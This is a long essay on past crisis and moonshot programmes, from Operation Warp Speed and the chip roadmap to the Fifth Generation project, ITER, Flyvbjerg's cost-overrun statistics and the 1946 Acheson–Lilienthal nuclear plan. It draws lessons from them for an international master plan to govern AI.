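Operation Warp Speed started in May 2020. Its managers supported six vaccines, two for each of three general methods of making a vaccine, called platforms. If one platform failed, four vaccines would remain. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein into the body's cells. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, and Novavax and Sanofi made the protein in a factory.

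Vaccine developers normally run their trials in sequence and build a factory only when the last one succeeds, because a factory for a failed vaccine is worthless. Warp Speed paid most of the companies to start manufacturing during the trials and promised to buy the vaccines. Pfizer took no American money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. The government took over the financial risk but kept the large trials.

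Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020. They authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 but later restricted it because of rare blood clots. Novavax arrived only in 2022, and the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines never reached the American public. A programme that had backed only the protein vaccines, which used the most established of the three methods, would have had no vaccine ready for the worst winter of the pandemic.

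*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* treats the balance between top-down and bottom-up direction as one of the main tradeoffs in a crisis. Operation Warp Speed used both, with officials choosing the platforms and deadlines and companies designing the vaccines.

In early fact sheets for Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme, officials promised 300 million doses by January 2021. They later promised only that the first doses would be available by then. Manufacturers had released about 64 million by the end of January, so the programme missed its original target but met the later one. Most people would still call it a success, since vaccines had usually taken years to develop. However, the science was unusually ready. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA and had already learned from work on an earlier coronavirus how to stabilise the protein they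 needed.

### The chip industry's roadmap

Companies and universities drew up the semiconductor roadmap together, with nobody in charge. In 1992 the American industry's trade association gathered engineers from chipmakers, equipment makers and universities to agree on what chips would need over the next fifteen years. Companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The group published a full edition every two years until the mid-2010s.

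Each edition set targets by year, such as how small a chip's features should be and how flat the silicon had to be to print them. This solved a problem much like that of Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe factory. A lens maker doesn't want to spend a billion dollars on a finer lens for printing chips if the light-sensitive coatings it needs will arrive four years later. With a shared date, each supplier could invest expecting the others to be ready. The tables also marked in red every target that nobody knew how to meet, so researchers could see where new methods were needed.

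The semiconductor roadmap set requirements and left companies to meet them. Companies kept their designs and prices private, and no one could punish them for ignoring a target. Many tried to beat the roadmap's dates. In the 1994 edition, 180-nanometre features were due in 2001, but leading chipmakers were producing them in 1999.

Some of the roadmap's targets were wrong. Around 2000 the engineers expected the next generation of printing machines to use 157-nanometre light. Companies spent heavily on it until 2003, when Intel dropped it and the industry turned to a cheaper method that put a film of water between the existing lens and the silicon. The next edition of the roadmap reflected the switch. The engineers also expected larger silicon wafers by 2012, but the companies gave up on them some years after that. These mistakes wasted money, but companies could abandon a target without asking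 permission.

### Wider effects on the economy

Supporters of new moonshots often claim that earlier ones paid for themselves through inventions that spread to the rest of the economy. Two pairs of economists have tested this claim and got quite different answers.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) argue in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* that the broader work of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is a better model than the Manhattan Project for some present-day problems. The office ran most of America's civilian war research and gave the Manhattan Project its start. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and rockets, among other things.

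Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured the long-run effect of OSRD funding on patenting in each technology field in each American county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory was. They compared county-field pairs in which OSRD had funded a large share of wartime patents with pairs in which it had funded none. Patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded pairs were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

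Neither later government money nor the wartime contractors' own patents seem to explain the gap. New companies and inventors moved in and attracted others. Some of this growth may have been drawn away from other counties, so Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. They found that American patenting grew over 50 percent more in the most heavily funded fields. That makes a national gain likely, though patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention. They are careful about applying the result today, because the American research system was small in 1940 and is now large and global.

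Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley asked the same question about NASA. NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at what it needed, so a simple comparison would mislead. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify which technologies mattered for space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already had those technologies, and so were likely to win NASA contracts whatever NASA preferred. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

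Space industries in those counties grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others (American Economic Association, *Technological spillovers*, 2025). But companies grew mostly by hiring and building more, and they did not become more productive. Other industries in the same county or neighbouring ones gained little. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for general government spending (Florida State University, 2026). The published paper, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), calls the economic effects modest.

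The 30-cent figure is uncertain. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put it at $1.60, and a change that large suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Neither version found a larger return than from ordinary spending, so that result is firmer. The study also leaves out services, NASA's research centres and its grants to universities, so it could miss benefits from those sources.

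Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development. OSRD also paid for applied work, but across a much wider range of fields, several of them new. This suggests that broad research programmes have wider benefits than a single mission does, but the two studies measure different things in different decades, so they can't establish it. Either way, Whalley seems right that the public should judge a mission by what completing it is worth, without counting on spillovers.

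### What the successes had in common

Total spending alone doesn't distinguish these programmes from less successful ones. The US government spent $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, on energy research in the 35 years after the 1973 oil crisis. The Manhattan Project and Apollo together cost $120 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Energy research never received more than 0.1 percent of national output in a year, while those two programmes each peaked at 0.4 percent, so slower spending may explain some of the difference in results.

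Its goals were also harder to combine, because officials wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean, and progress on one goal could set back another. Officials also weren't the customers. NASA was the customer for its Moon rocket, but a new kind of power station has to attract companies that can buy a cheaper one. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who say that neither project depended on many people and firms adopting its technology.

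All four successful programmes had a goal that an outsider could check, and each started when the basic science was at least within reach. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s. Governments were also ready to pay for the result, although very few people could hold the government to account for the Manhattan Project. Three of the four programmes tried different methods in parallel in some form, which helps because the methods seldom all fail at once. Apollo's planners instead compared their options on paper and then built one, so parallel attempts are apparently not essential when the engineering is well enough understood.

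A deadline also helped, though it does little on its own. Apollo's deadline forced NASA to choose a route to the Moon and gave Congress a natural point to stop funding the programme. The Manhattan Project had no rule for stopping when its original purpose disappeared.

### The Genesis Mission

American officials have compared the Genesis Mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that gives scientists AI models, supercomputers and government data. Its aims have since grown to include doubling the productivity and impact of American research, and Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* gives the timeframe as a decade.

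The Genesis Mission order required a first demonstration by mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. After several delays, the Energy Department showed the platform in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a recorded video that impressed some of the audience and disappointed others. On the same day, the department announced awards to 278 teams, most of them small and 168 led by universities. The largest award is $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker and cheaper to build. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the department added $159 million in October for 12 bigger projects, including fusion and rare-earth metals.

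FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by the mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the energy department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress had rejected the request. A Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said a shortage of money was limiting it.

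By then Gil could point to a working platform, hundreds of funded teams and many cleaned-up datasets. It is too early to expect proof that science has become more productive, and it isn't clear what would count as proof, because "productivity and impact" has no clear endpoint like Apollo's Moon landing. Genesis also differs from Apollo in scale. The American economy now produces about $30 trillion a year, so a programme on Apollo's scale, at 0.4 percent of output, would get $120 billion a year, many times what Genesis has. With 278 teams in dozens of fields, Genesis looks more like OSRD, and Gross and Sampat's results suggest that OSRD could be the better model.

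### What a plan for AI, the economy and space would lack

Parts of a master plan are quite similar to the successful programmes. Devices that check what a data centre is doing have a testable purpose, and governments are their obvious buyers. The United States and China could commit to buying several competing designs before the devices exist, as Warp Speed did with vaccines. Progress in counting chips can also be measured.

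The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits alignment research less well. Segrè could measure plutonium-240 and know that the gun design wouldn't work, but researchers have no comparable way to measure whether an AI smarter than they are has the goals they intended. Companies could try many methods in parallel under Plan A, but that helps only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Plan A schedules alignment to become a science in 2038, so for most of its length the plan would lack the scientific basis that the Manhattan Project had at the start.

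The economic part resembles energy research. Its goals include growth, security for people who lose their jobs and a stable balance between countries, and these can conflict. It serves billions of people, and no finance ministry can decide on their behalf that it has succeeded. It also has no end point. Congress could end Apollo once the astronauts were home, but a government that stopped paying a citizen's dividend in 2041 would leave most of its adults without an income. In the space part, permanent property rights in other star systems have no completion date or single buyer, and the technology they require is not available.

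The chip roadmap coordinated an entire industry without a central authority or outside enforcement because every company gained by reaching a target early. Plan A, by contrast, needs companies to stay below a ceiling, and a company that got ahead of the others would be breaking the agreement, so governments would have to enforce the limit.

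## Which programmes fell short, and how common is that?

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the American Strategic Computing programme and Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and Europe's Human Brain Project all missed their main announced goals. The international fusion reactor ITER may still reach its goal, but about 18 years later than first scheduled. Missing a target is normal for large projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected records of more than 16,000 of them, found that only about one in 200 met its budget, schedule and promised benefits. Most of these are projects such as railways, dams and computer systems, so the figure is only a rough guide for a plan to govern AI.

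### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer deduces the answer. For example, if the programmer states that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and adds a rule defining grandmothers, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. Useful systems would need an enormous number of these deductions, so the engineers planned machines with many processors that could test many rules at once. They aimed for 100 million to a billion deductions a second, when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000.

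*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built several working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one, because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that general-purpose workstations could do the same jobs for less. Logic programming and parallel processing were also hard to combine. A logic program normally searches by trying one rule, then going back to try another if the first leads nowhere. To keep many processors working together, the project's languages made each choice final, which gave up much of the searching that had made logic programming attractive.

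In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. A New York Times story from that week, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, argued that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability, because the computer industry had gone in a different direction since 1982.

The project did have a procedure for changing its plans. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, managers divided the ten years into three stages and settled each stage's details and budget only after seeing the results of the previous one. Yet *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) criticises the programme for fixing many of its phases, milestones and hardware choices in advance, an approach it considers better suited to industrial development than to basic research. These descriptions can both be accurate, because the engineers could revise how they pursued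 logic programming, and early on they switched to a different kind of logic language, but no review seems to have seriously considered giving up logic programming itself.

Defenders of the Fifth Generation project mostly cite its benefits to the people involved. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) describes how engineers from rival companies worked side by side at the project's institute, used email when few Japanese firms did, and earned an unusual number of PhDs. Several became professors. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) agrees that the project spread knowledge well, partly because borrowing staff from companies got round the Japanese habit of staying with one employer, but doubts that it is a good model for later projects. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven) goes furthest, calling the planning the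 most valuable part because it brought experts together to agree on where computing was heading. The experts agreed on the wrong direction, which weakens this defence.

Some of this praise should be discounted. *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* shows that the organisers invited foreign scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and Tick had held a visiting post there. But some of the by-products had been aims from the start. Shapiro (1992) looked up what he had written about the project ten years earlier and found two aims. The project failed at the first, which was to build the systems that the main computer applications of the next decade would need, but partly achieved the second, which was to raise Japan's prestige through original research.

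It was also half right about hardware. Today's AI runs on massively parallel chips, but they run neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than logic programs.

### A master plan for machine intelligence

Congress's alarm at the Fifth Generation helped DARPA, the US military's research agency, win money for its own programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces just over $1 billion of spending between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew funding before Roland and Shiman had finished, so they had inside access but little reason to flatter the agency.

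DARPA's Strategic Computing programme has been called "a master plan for an entire campaign". Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. Better tools for making chips would lead to better chips, which would go into new kinds of computer. Those computers would run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA would advance every layer at once and then connect them.

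Kahn thought nobody could predict which uses would result, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for a pyramid. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper built the pitch around three military products: a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. All three had milestones and dates, although much of the technology they depended on did not exist.

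The pilot's assistant, for example, needed five expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, for tasks such as planning the mission and choosing tactics. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated it in a simulated flight, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computer took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of work. Its builders had expected this because they were counting on faster computers from elsewhere in the programme. But the assistant's managers had no authority over the managers developing those computers, who set their own priorities. Although computers and speech recognition progressed well, it was clear by about 1991 that the assistant would never be finished.

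Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing. Kahn, Cooper and the executive they had hired to reconcile their ideas all left in 1985. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. A later office head, Jack Schwartz, withdrew support from expert systems because they were making little progress. That decision was sensible in itself, but the rest of the programme needed expert systems. Another office head, Stephen Squires, gradually replaced the goal of machine intelligence with that of raw computing speed. DARPA then moved its efforts to a new programme called high performance computing and let Strategic Computing lapse without a public review.

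Strategic Computing had considerable by-products. It helped make massively parallel computers practical, met or exceeded its ambitious targets for speech recognition, and paid for a service that manufactured university researchers' chip designs. The naval planning system worked, and so did DART, a program for planning military transport that DARPA added along the way. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's usefulness in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, though they don't test it. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what DARPA might have got by backing networking instead.

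Roland and Shiman contrast Apollo with research programmes. Apollo's managers could coordinate millions of parts because the parts existed or were within reach, and extra money could bring a late one back on schedule. In research, somebody still has to invent the parts, and no planner can arrange in advance how to connect things that may never exist. A master plan has the same difficulty wherever one of its three strands relies on an unsolved problem in another.

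### Synthetic fuel and the price of oil

After the Iranian revolution had more than doubled the price of oil, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to help private companies turn coal and oil shale into liquid fuel and gas. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It provided for about $20 billion at first and as much as $88 billion in all.

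The cost to the government depended on the price of oil. Suppose a shale plant can make a barrel for $60. If oil sells for $80, as many forecasters then expected it soon would, the plant earns a profit and the government's guarantee costs nothing. If oil sells for $30, the government has to cover a loss of $30 on every barrel, so its losses grow as the programme nears its production target. At 500,000 barrels a day, it would lose $5.5 billion a year.

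Oil prices peaked in 1981 and then gradually fell. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned its Colony shale project in Colorado, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. The corporation also had problems of its own making, including resignations that left its board unable to make decisions for much of 1984. Congress closed it down around the start of 1986, as the oil price was collapsing. The few plants it had backed had a combined capacity of less than 5 percent of the 1987 target.

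One of them, the Cool Water plant in California, was a technical success. It turned coal into gas and burned it to make electricity, with much less pollution than an ordinary coal plant, and engineers used what they learned there in later plants. The early closure also deserves some credit, because Congress spent only a small fraction of the money it had authorised. Carrying on to the 1992 target out of determination would have been far worse.

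### The human brain in a computer

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission made his Human Brain Project one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of over €1 billion over ten years. The project promised to combine existing knowledge of the brain, simulate the brain on supercomputers, and apply the results to medicine and computing.

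Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. Nobody had mapped the connections in a human brain or knew how much detail a simulation needed. Success was also hard to define, since a model could reproduce some electrical patterns without explaining how people remember faces.

The dispute reached a crisis in 2014, when the project's leaders dropped most of the research on cognition from its core plans. On 7 July more than 150 scientists published an open letter to the Commission, and several hundred others soon added their names. They said the project was too narrow and badly governed, asked for an independent review, and threatened to boycott the project. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The project replaced the three-man executive that had included Markram, restored cognitive research, and put most of its effort into shared tools for brain research.

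By the time the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it had spent roughly €600 million. It left behind detailed atlases of the brain, two unusual brain-inspired computers, models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and an online platform for sharing data. These are respectable results for the money, but the project did not simulate a human brain. The correction worked because the critics held university posts and had other sources of money, so they could refuse to take part. Critics of a plan that controlled nearly all the research in a field would find that harder.

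### ITER's changing schedule

ITER, under construction in southern France, is meant to show that fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. Magnets will hold extremely hot hydrogen inside a ring-shaped steel chamber, where the nuclei join and release heat. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it.

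When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to start in 2016. Later estimates have mostly been above €20 billion. Nobody can give an exact total because the members contribute mainly finished components and little money, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. This arrangement gives each country's companies experience with the technology, but it also leaves the director-general dependent on factories he doesn't control.

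| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | Brief low-power test in December 2025 | Research operations in 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full power | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's 2024 schedule added about €5 billion to the cost. Presenting it, Becoulet listed the reasons as late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the nuclear regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Some faults were small but hard to reach. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) that tests in 2021 revealed leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, where engineers found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep. They decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a section they had already installed.

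Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, played down the loss of the 2025 test, calling it "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. He has a point, since the test would have used a current of 100 kiloamperes, while research operations will go up to 15 megaamperes, 150 times as much, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The dates for first operation therefore can't be compared directly, so the delay is better measured by the date for deuterium-tritium fusion, which slipped by four years.

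ITER's leaders also used the delay to change the design. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* reports that they replaced the chamber's planned beryllium lining with tungsten, which future power plants are more likely to use.

The news since then has been better. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections, almost six months early (photographs in World Nuclear News' *In pictures*, 2026), and by October Europe had delivered the last section of the chamber. Channel 24 reports in *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* that the final installation has moved from December 2027 to mid-2027. According to ITER (2026), the members' council kept the 2024 schedule in force at its June meeting, so the dates for operation have not changed.

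ITER also reported in November 2025 that its schedule and cost indices had stayed above 1.0 for two years. A schedule index above 1 means that the project has completed more work, by value, than it had planned to complete by that date. ITER's managers drew up the current plan in 2024, after missing the previous one, and the start of research is still 18 years behind the 2006 schedule.

### Four causes, with different remedies

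| Programme | Main cause | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | A wrong technical bet | Ordinary microprocessors improved very quickly |
| Strategic Computing | A bet on parts that nobody had yet invented | Divided control and a high turnover of leaders |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | A fall in the price of oil | Weak management |
| Human Brain Project | A goal too vague to test | Control by a few people who shared one view |
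| ITER | Control divided among seven members | Faulty parts and unrealistic schedules |

These assignments are partly a matter of judgement. The Fifth Generation arguably suffered as much from a changed world as from a bad bet, since its specialised machines might have sold well if ordinary chips had stopped improving.

The causes should still be separated because their remedies differ. Backing rival methods, as Operation Warp Speed did with its vaccines, protects against a wrong technical bet. It does not protect against a fall in the oil price, which would have made every method of producing synthetic fuel uneconomic. To limit that risk, a programme needs a rule that ends or shrinks it when outside conditions change. If its goals are vague, it needs a test that outsiders can apply before the money is spent.

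Divided control has no simple remedy, because concentrating authority speeds up a programme that is going in the right direction but also makes it harder to find out when the direction is wrong. ITER would probably have gone faster if one body had chosen all the suppliers, and Strategic Computing might have finished its pilot's assistant if one manager had directed the work on both the software and the computers. But the Human Brain Project gave a small group plenty of control, and the group used it to exclude the people who disagreed.

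Plan A could run into all four problems. An unexpected advance in algorithms could make its ten-year estimate for a secret AI project wrong, two rival governments would share control, and alignment research still has no agreed test of success. A four-year delay like ITER's would also push the alignment work past the date when the hidden chips start to matter.

### What Flyvbjerg counted

Five well-known cases can't show how often programmes disappoint. Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, has spent decades collecting data on large projects of more than 20 types in 136 countries. He and the journalist Dan Gardner published the overall results in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023):

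- 47.9 percent met their budget or did better.
- 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule.
- 0.5 percent met their budget and schedule and also delivered the benefits they had promised.

About half of the projects kept to their budgets. Fewer than one in five of those also finished on time, and only about one in 17 of the projects that did both also delivered their benefits.

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts any miss as a failure. A railway that opens a month late and carries 99 percent of the expected passengers falls into the same group as one that nobody uses. The size of the overruns is more informative. Flyvbjerg calculates an overrun as

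(actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost,

with inflation removed. He takes the estimate from the moment when somebody decided to go ahead. The averages vary enormously between types of project.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with overruns of 50 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
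| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

Information technology stands out because most of its projects stay fairly close to budget, but the 18 percent with large overruns exceed it by an average of 447 percent. A planner who looked only at the typical IT project would badly underestimate the risk.

Solar power does well because a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders get better with practice and can replace a bad panel cheaply. A nuclear plant is one huge object that has to be nearly complete before anyone can use it. This suggests that, in a master plan, inspection equipment built in large numbers would be much easier to deliver on budget than a single global institution that has to work the first time.

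Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to people's natural optimism about their own plans and to sponsors deliberately making their estimates look good to get approval. Because of this second practice, governments that choose the proposals with the best figures on paper will tend to choose the ones whose figures are most wrong. Cooper's three military products were a fairly mild example, as he knew how uncertain the technology was but promised dates because Congress wanted them.

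Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this research in 2018. They argued that costs often grow because clients change what they ask for, not because anyone was deluded or lying, and that the choice of starting estimate inflates the overruns. Suppose engineers first guess that a bridge will cost $100 million, the government approves it at $150 million, a builder signs a contract for $170 million, and the final bill is $180 million. The overrun is 80, 20 or 6 percent, depending on which estimate one uses. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the figure at approval is the right one, since decision-makers relied on it. This seems correct for judging the decision, though it can be unfair to the builder. The complaint that other researchers can't check much of the data, because it isn't public, is harder to answer.

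Staying within budget is also a poor measure of a programme's worth. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its first estimate, but few people call it a failure for that reason.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties could be a good thing. In 1967, after visiting projects financed by the World Bank, he described a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, that was designed to use bamboo from nearby forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every several decades. The managers organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the country, brought it in by river, and began testing other fast-growing plants. The mill ended up with a more varied supply of raw material than its designers had planned.

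Hirschman concluded that people underestimate their own creativity, so if they foresaw every difficulty, they would turn down projects they could have completed. He thought it lucky when a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties until a project is too far along to abandon, because people then have to be inventive. He saw this mainly as a help to societies with little experience of large projects, not as a general rule.

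Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea in 2016 with data on 2,062 projects. They reasoned that if hidden difficulties usually bring out enough creativity to make up for them, benefits should exceed forecasts by more than costs do. Instead, costs were on average about 39 percent higher than forecast and benefits about 10 percent lower. Hirschman's pattern fitted 22 percent of the projects. In the other 78 percent, ignorance of the difficulties had done harm, which they called the "malevolent hiding hand".

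Forecast errors of that size can turn a good project into a bad one. If planners expect to spend $100 million for benefits worth $150 million, and both forecasts are wrong by the average amount, they spend $139 million for benefits worth $135 million.

Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, called the test a straw man. It measures whether a project delivered the benefits its planners had forecast, whereas Hirschman was interested in benefits they hadn't thought of. Nobody had promised DART in 1983, for example, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data would not include a benefit like that.

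Ika is right about this, but almost any project that employs clever people for ten years will produce something useful, so counting unexpected benefits requires comparing them with what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. The defenders of the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing don't make that comparison. Tick comes closest by asking whether Japan needed a national project to build its networks of engineers. He suggests that a permanent research institute could have built them without the pressure to deliver products.

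Hirschman's claim is partly about projects that cautious people never began, which neither side can measure because no database contains them.

Even if Hirschman was right about paper mills, his argument fits AI badly. The mill's managers had time to look for more bamboo, and the worst possible outcome was that the mill closed. If planners discover the main difficulty only after handing power to superintelligent machines, nobody might be able to devise a solution.

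### Why famous cases mislead

The best-known programmes are the ones that writers found interesting. Suppose 20 out of 100 programmes succeed. Ten of the successes become famous, but only five of the failures do, because most failed programmes end quietly. A reader who knows only the famous ones would conclude that programmes succeed two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one-fifth. Opponents of big government can make the opposite mistake by collecting spectacular failures.

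Strategic Computing failed after costing $1 billion, and Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's directors never mentioned it when they listed the agency's successes for Congress. Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a review after any research programme on that scale. They also suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail. The agency accepts this because a few large successes can make up for the rest, but that works only if it can afford each failure.

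In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six large American programmes to commercialise new technology, including synthetic fuels, a supersonic airliner and the space shuttle. They judged that only one, a NASA programme on communications satellites, had clearly achieved its aims and been worth the money. Six programmes are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they didn't pick them at random.

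Flyvbjerg's database is much larger but also has gaps. It can include only projects with usable records, and he suspects that well-run organisations are more willing to share theirs, which would make the true figures worse. Projects cancelled halfway also have no final cost to compare with the estimate. The synthetic fuel programme would have had a very large overrun if Congress had finished it, but because it was closed early, it barely shows up in statistics like these.

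The comparison with AI has a further weakness. Unlike a bridge, which has a design, a completion date and a count of the vehicles that cross it, rules for AI have no final cost, and nobody ever finishes carrying them out. The people subject to the rules also react to them, unlike the rivers and rock that bridge builders work with. Flyvbjerg's figures are therefore most useful for the parts of a master plan that somebody has to build, such as monitoring equipment and secure data centres. For these, his averages give a better first estimate than the builders' own.

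Whether the agreement runs late or over budget matters less than how the world would have fared without it. A treaty that prevented a disaster would be a bargain even at five times its estimated cost. Limiting the wrong thing could make a treaty worse than none, even if it kept perfectly to schedule.

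## Can rival governments be held to one plan?

Rival governments have kept narrow, verified agreements for as long as thirty years, but they have never let an international body own or run a dangerous technology for them. The United States proposed such a body for nuclear energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Later treaties required less, and several worked well until one side decided it would be better off without them. Plan A would leave AI with companies, but it would let rival inspectors into far more places than any nuclear treaty has.

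### Owning the uranium

In January 1946 the US government asked Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, how to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. He relied on a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned electricity company, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific voice. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March, rejected a system in which governments would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of the people running it. The panel also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen.

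The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that made material for bombs. Countries could still operate safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any independent uranium mining would break the rules, whatever the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that a government seizing those on its soil would alarm the others and still leave them with plants of their own. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia rest on similar reasoning, except that both sides would lose their machines.

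President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea, and on 14 June Baruch put a tougher version to a new United Nations commission. He added penalties for violators and insisted that permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape them. Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal five days later.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
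| First step | The authority takes control of mines and plants | A treaty bans atomic bombs, and owners destroy them within three months |
| Later step | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has | Governments work out how to check compliance |
| Veto over punishment | Abolished | Kept |

The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its uranium while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy those bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow in late December, a few days before the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

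Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he would probably have refused any scheme that let foreigners inspect it. Acheson thought Baruch's demand about the veto was provocative, and also pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

Plan A is meant to avoid the dispute over the order of steps by having both governments stop training and admit inspectors at about the same time. But the country in the lead gives up much more than its rival when both publish their research.

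### Inspecting what others own

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much smaller job than Baruch's authority would have had. Governments and companies keep their own reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts with seals, cameras and visits. They aim to notice in time if anyone diverts enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency can't punish anyone, but it can report a country to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have their vetoes.

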